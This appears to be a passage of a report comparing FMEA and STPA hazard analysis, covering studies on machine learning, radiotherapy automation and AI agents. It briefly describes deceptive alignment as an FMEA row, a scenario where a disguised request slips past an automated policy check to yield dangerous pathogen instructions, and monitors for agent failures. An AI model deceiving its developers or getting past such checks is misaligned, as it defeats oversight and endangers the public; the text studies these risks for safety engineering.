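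*Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* explains that a hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) divides a process into parts and applies guide words to each to find departures from what the designers intended. The words include "more", "less" and "reverse". Applying "more" to the alerts that reach one doctor reveals the overload, but applying it to one ward at a time would miss the problem, because no ward sends more alerts than the specification allows.

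### Does STPA find more than FMEA?

STPA's advantage has some experimental support outside machine learning. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students applied FMEA, fault trees and STPA to the software for train doors, antilock brakes and aircraft collision warnings. They identified more distinct safety requirements with STPA but needed more time. They found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand. Counting requirements does not show which ones would prevent accidents, and experienced engineers might get different results.

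For machine learning, the evidence begins with interviewees' first impressions of the methods. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), mentioned earlier under the names of co-authors Kroll and Moon, reports interviews with 11 researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers from six companies. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, then discussed it for about ten minutes.

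The participants liked the structure of both methods but thought FMEA lacked a systematic way to consider how people interact with a model. STPA seemed better to them at this because it includes the people affected and the other systems around the model, though one ethicist warned that a diagram of control loops would oversimplify social relations. The participants also expected STPA to need more training and more cooperation between teams, and wanted concrete evidence that it worked before adopting it.

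These reactions show what might discourage companies from using either method, but not which one finds more failures. The participants had no expertise in safety engineering, most came from large multinational companies, and there was not enough time to discuss the last step of STPA properly.

A later study, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), applied both methods to software that generates images from written descriptions. The researchers drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who develop or evaluate such models. They then analysed three stages, and the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

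| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with safety filters | 14 | 16 |
| A filmmaker using the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals are a coincidence. Rismani and colleagues did not try to make the lists complete, and they analysed only some of the control actions and some of the filmmaker's steps. The failures each method found are more informative than the totals. Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove non-English text could also delete new English words, including those used mainly by particular social groups, making the product less useful to artists from those groups. Only STPA identified failures between teams. For example, the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the engineers to build the filters. FMEA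 was especially thorough about the steps of a process.

This is better evidence than the interviews because the researchers carried out the analyses. But the same person led both, so ideas from one could have influenced the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they checked their findings against published concerns, not against failures in a real product.

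Newer work supports the idea that STPA is good at finding problems in how people and machines interact. In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025) studied a highly automated system that makes a new treatment plan from a scan taken while the patient is on the table. They identified 119 control actions and 496 ways these could be unsafe. Most of the 496 came from how staff interacted with the system, not from system failures. Among the recurring causes, distraction or accidental omission accounted for 20.1% and rushing for 17.2%. Staff who rush because the patient is waiting are much like the doctor with eight alerts.

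The analysis took a year of monthly meetings, with several hours of work between meetings. Treatments began during the study, so Foote and colleagues could not measure whether their changes reduced errors. Other hospitals had applied FMEA to the same product, but with different teams and mostly different surrounding software, so comparing the lists would not fairly test the methods.

No one seems to have published a fair test. Such a test would give equally experienced teams the same learned component and the same number of hours, then count how many of the later failures each team had predicted.

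### General-purpose models and agents

An FMEA starts with a list of functions. The sepsis model has only one, but a large language model might summarise a contract, write a program or answer a medical question, and its developer cannot list everything people will ask it to do. Severity is just as hard to rate in advance, because a wrong number that is harmless in a quiz may be fatal in a prescription.

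In the 2022 interviews, participants doubted that FMEA or STPA would work for a system with no defined use or with many uses. One researcher said that a large model's functions are spread through it without clear boundaries, which makes them hard to separate into the rows of an FMEA table. Participants also found it hard to draw a control structure for the model itself.

STPA works better on the system around a model. A team can say who may switch off a learned controller and what information that person needs, even if nobody can say what each part of the network does. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA to three real AI cases and concluded that its concepts and steps carry over readily to AI. *RL-STPA* (2026) has to reinterpret the steps for controllers that learn by trial and error, because the steps were designed for engineered parts.

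Touzet and colleagues give an example FMEA row for an advanced model. The component is the training meant to make the model follow human intentions. The failure mode is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but pursues others. The cause is training that rewards outputs that trick human reviewers, and the effect is harmful action that nobody asked for. They rate the severity as catastrophic, detection as extremely unlikely, and occurrence as "low but non-zero". They conclude that the row justifies further investigation and investment in controls.

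The conclusion is reasonable, but the occurrence score contributes little to it. With S = 10 and D = 10, the RPN is at least 100 whatever the team guesses for O. Under the car industry's Action Priority table, the guess would matter far too much, because changing O from 1 to 2 raises the rating from low to high. A severity gate would send the row to review whatever the value of O. The reviewers would then have to break the row down, because it puts a long chain of events on one line and gives little idea of where to intervene.

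Touzet and colleagues' STPA example is more specific. In it, an automated policy check approves a disguised request for a laboratory procedure, a person who could override the decision acts too late, and the user gets instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. To prevent this, a team could improve the check, speed up the override or limit what the model reveals while a decision is pending. Both examples are illustrations, so they do not show how well either method would work on a real model.

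A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model cannot list everything the model might do. It can avoid part of this problem by analysing the product instead, because it knows what the product, such as an invoice-checking service, is supposed to do. If the product is an agent, the company can also list the tools the agent may use, such as those for reading customer records, searching the web, sending emails and paying invoices. A team can then work through each tool in an ordinary FMEA. For the payment tool, the failure modes include paying twice, paying the wrong supplier and paying before the goods arrive.

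FMEA cannot cover every sequence of actions, because an agent with four tools can use them in more than a million different ten-step sequences, even before the team considers what each email contains. Some dangerous sequences consist entirely of permitted steps, as when the agent reads a customer's record and then copies it into an email to a supplier. STPA is more useful here because analysts use it to identify when an otherwise acceptable action becomes unsafe. The result could be a rule that the agent may not email outsiders after opening a customer record unless a person approves the message.

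*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* offers some evidence that connections between steps matter. It sorts agent failures into the four severity classes of MIL-STD-882E. Its test system checked sets of accounting documents in several stages, and the researchers had planted errors in some of the documents. Over 220 runs, the monitors produced 10,210 marginal findings and 243 critical ones. Monitors that examined single runs mostly reported the same minor defects each time. Among monitors that compared runs, 24% of findings were critical, and these came from faults in how the stages fitted together.

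Sending people only the critical findings reduced the number they had to read by a factor of 43. But the monitors' results were no different for documents with planted errors than for clean ones. The paper concludes that a team should repair the connections first, because their faults hide the other errors. The result also shows that sorting by severity cannot help with a failure that no monitor reports. The documents were synthetic and the agent was an early version with known defects, so other systems could give very different proportions.

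### FMEA as one input to a safety case

A defender of FMEA can accept these limits and reply that a worksheet only has to be one input to a safety case, since other analyses can cover interactions. Touzet and colleagues similarly argue that a safety case cannot replace risk models, because the people who write one look for enough evidence to support a claim of safety and do not trace every way the system could cause harm. They also cite Leveson's warning that these writers tend to favour evidence that supports the claim, and her advice that they should try to show that the system is unsafe. FMEA helps with this because every row of the worksheet describes a possible failure.

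The reply holds only if the safety case includes another analysis. The hospital could complete every row for the model, the software and the phone without noticing the queue. A reviewer can test for this kind of gap by asking which document compares the number of alerts with the number of doctors on duty at night.

FMEA is better for detailed work on a part or process the team already understands, such as a sensor circuit or the steps that clean the training data. The engineers who run a process can analyse it themselves, whereas Rismani and colleagues think STPA needs people who can see the whole system. They suggest starting STPA before FMEA because it is often harder to change how a system's parts interact than to change one part. The team can then use the severities from STPA in the FMEA.

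FMEA also produces a ranked list, with all the faults of the RPN, while STPA leaves the team to choose how to set priorities. Foote and colleagues used a detection rating. They looked for remedies only for the 239 unsafe control actions that existing checks might miss, and set aside the 257 that those checks should catch. But 262 of the 496 could lead to wrongly delivered radiation, so at least 23 of those were set aside. A team that switches to STPA therefore still has to decide whether good detection justifies taking no further action on a potentially fatal failure.
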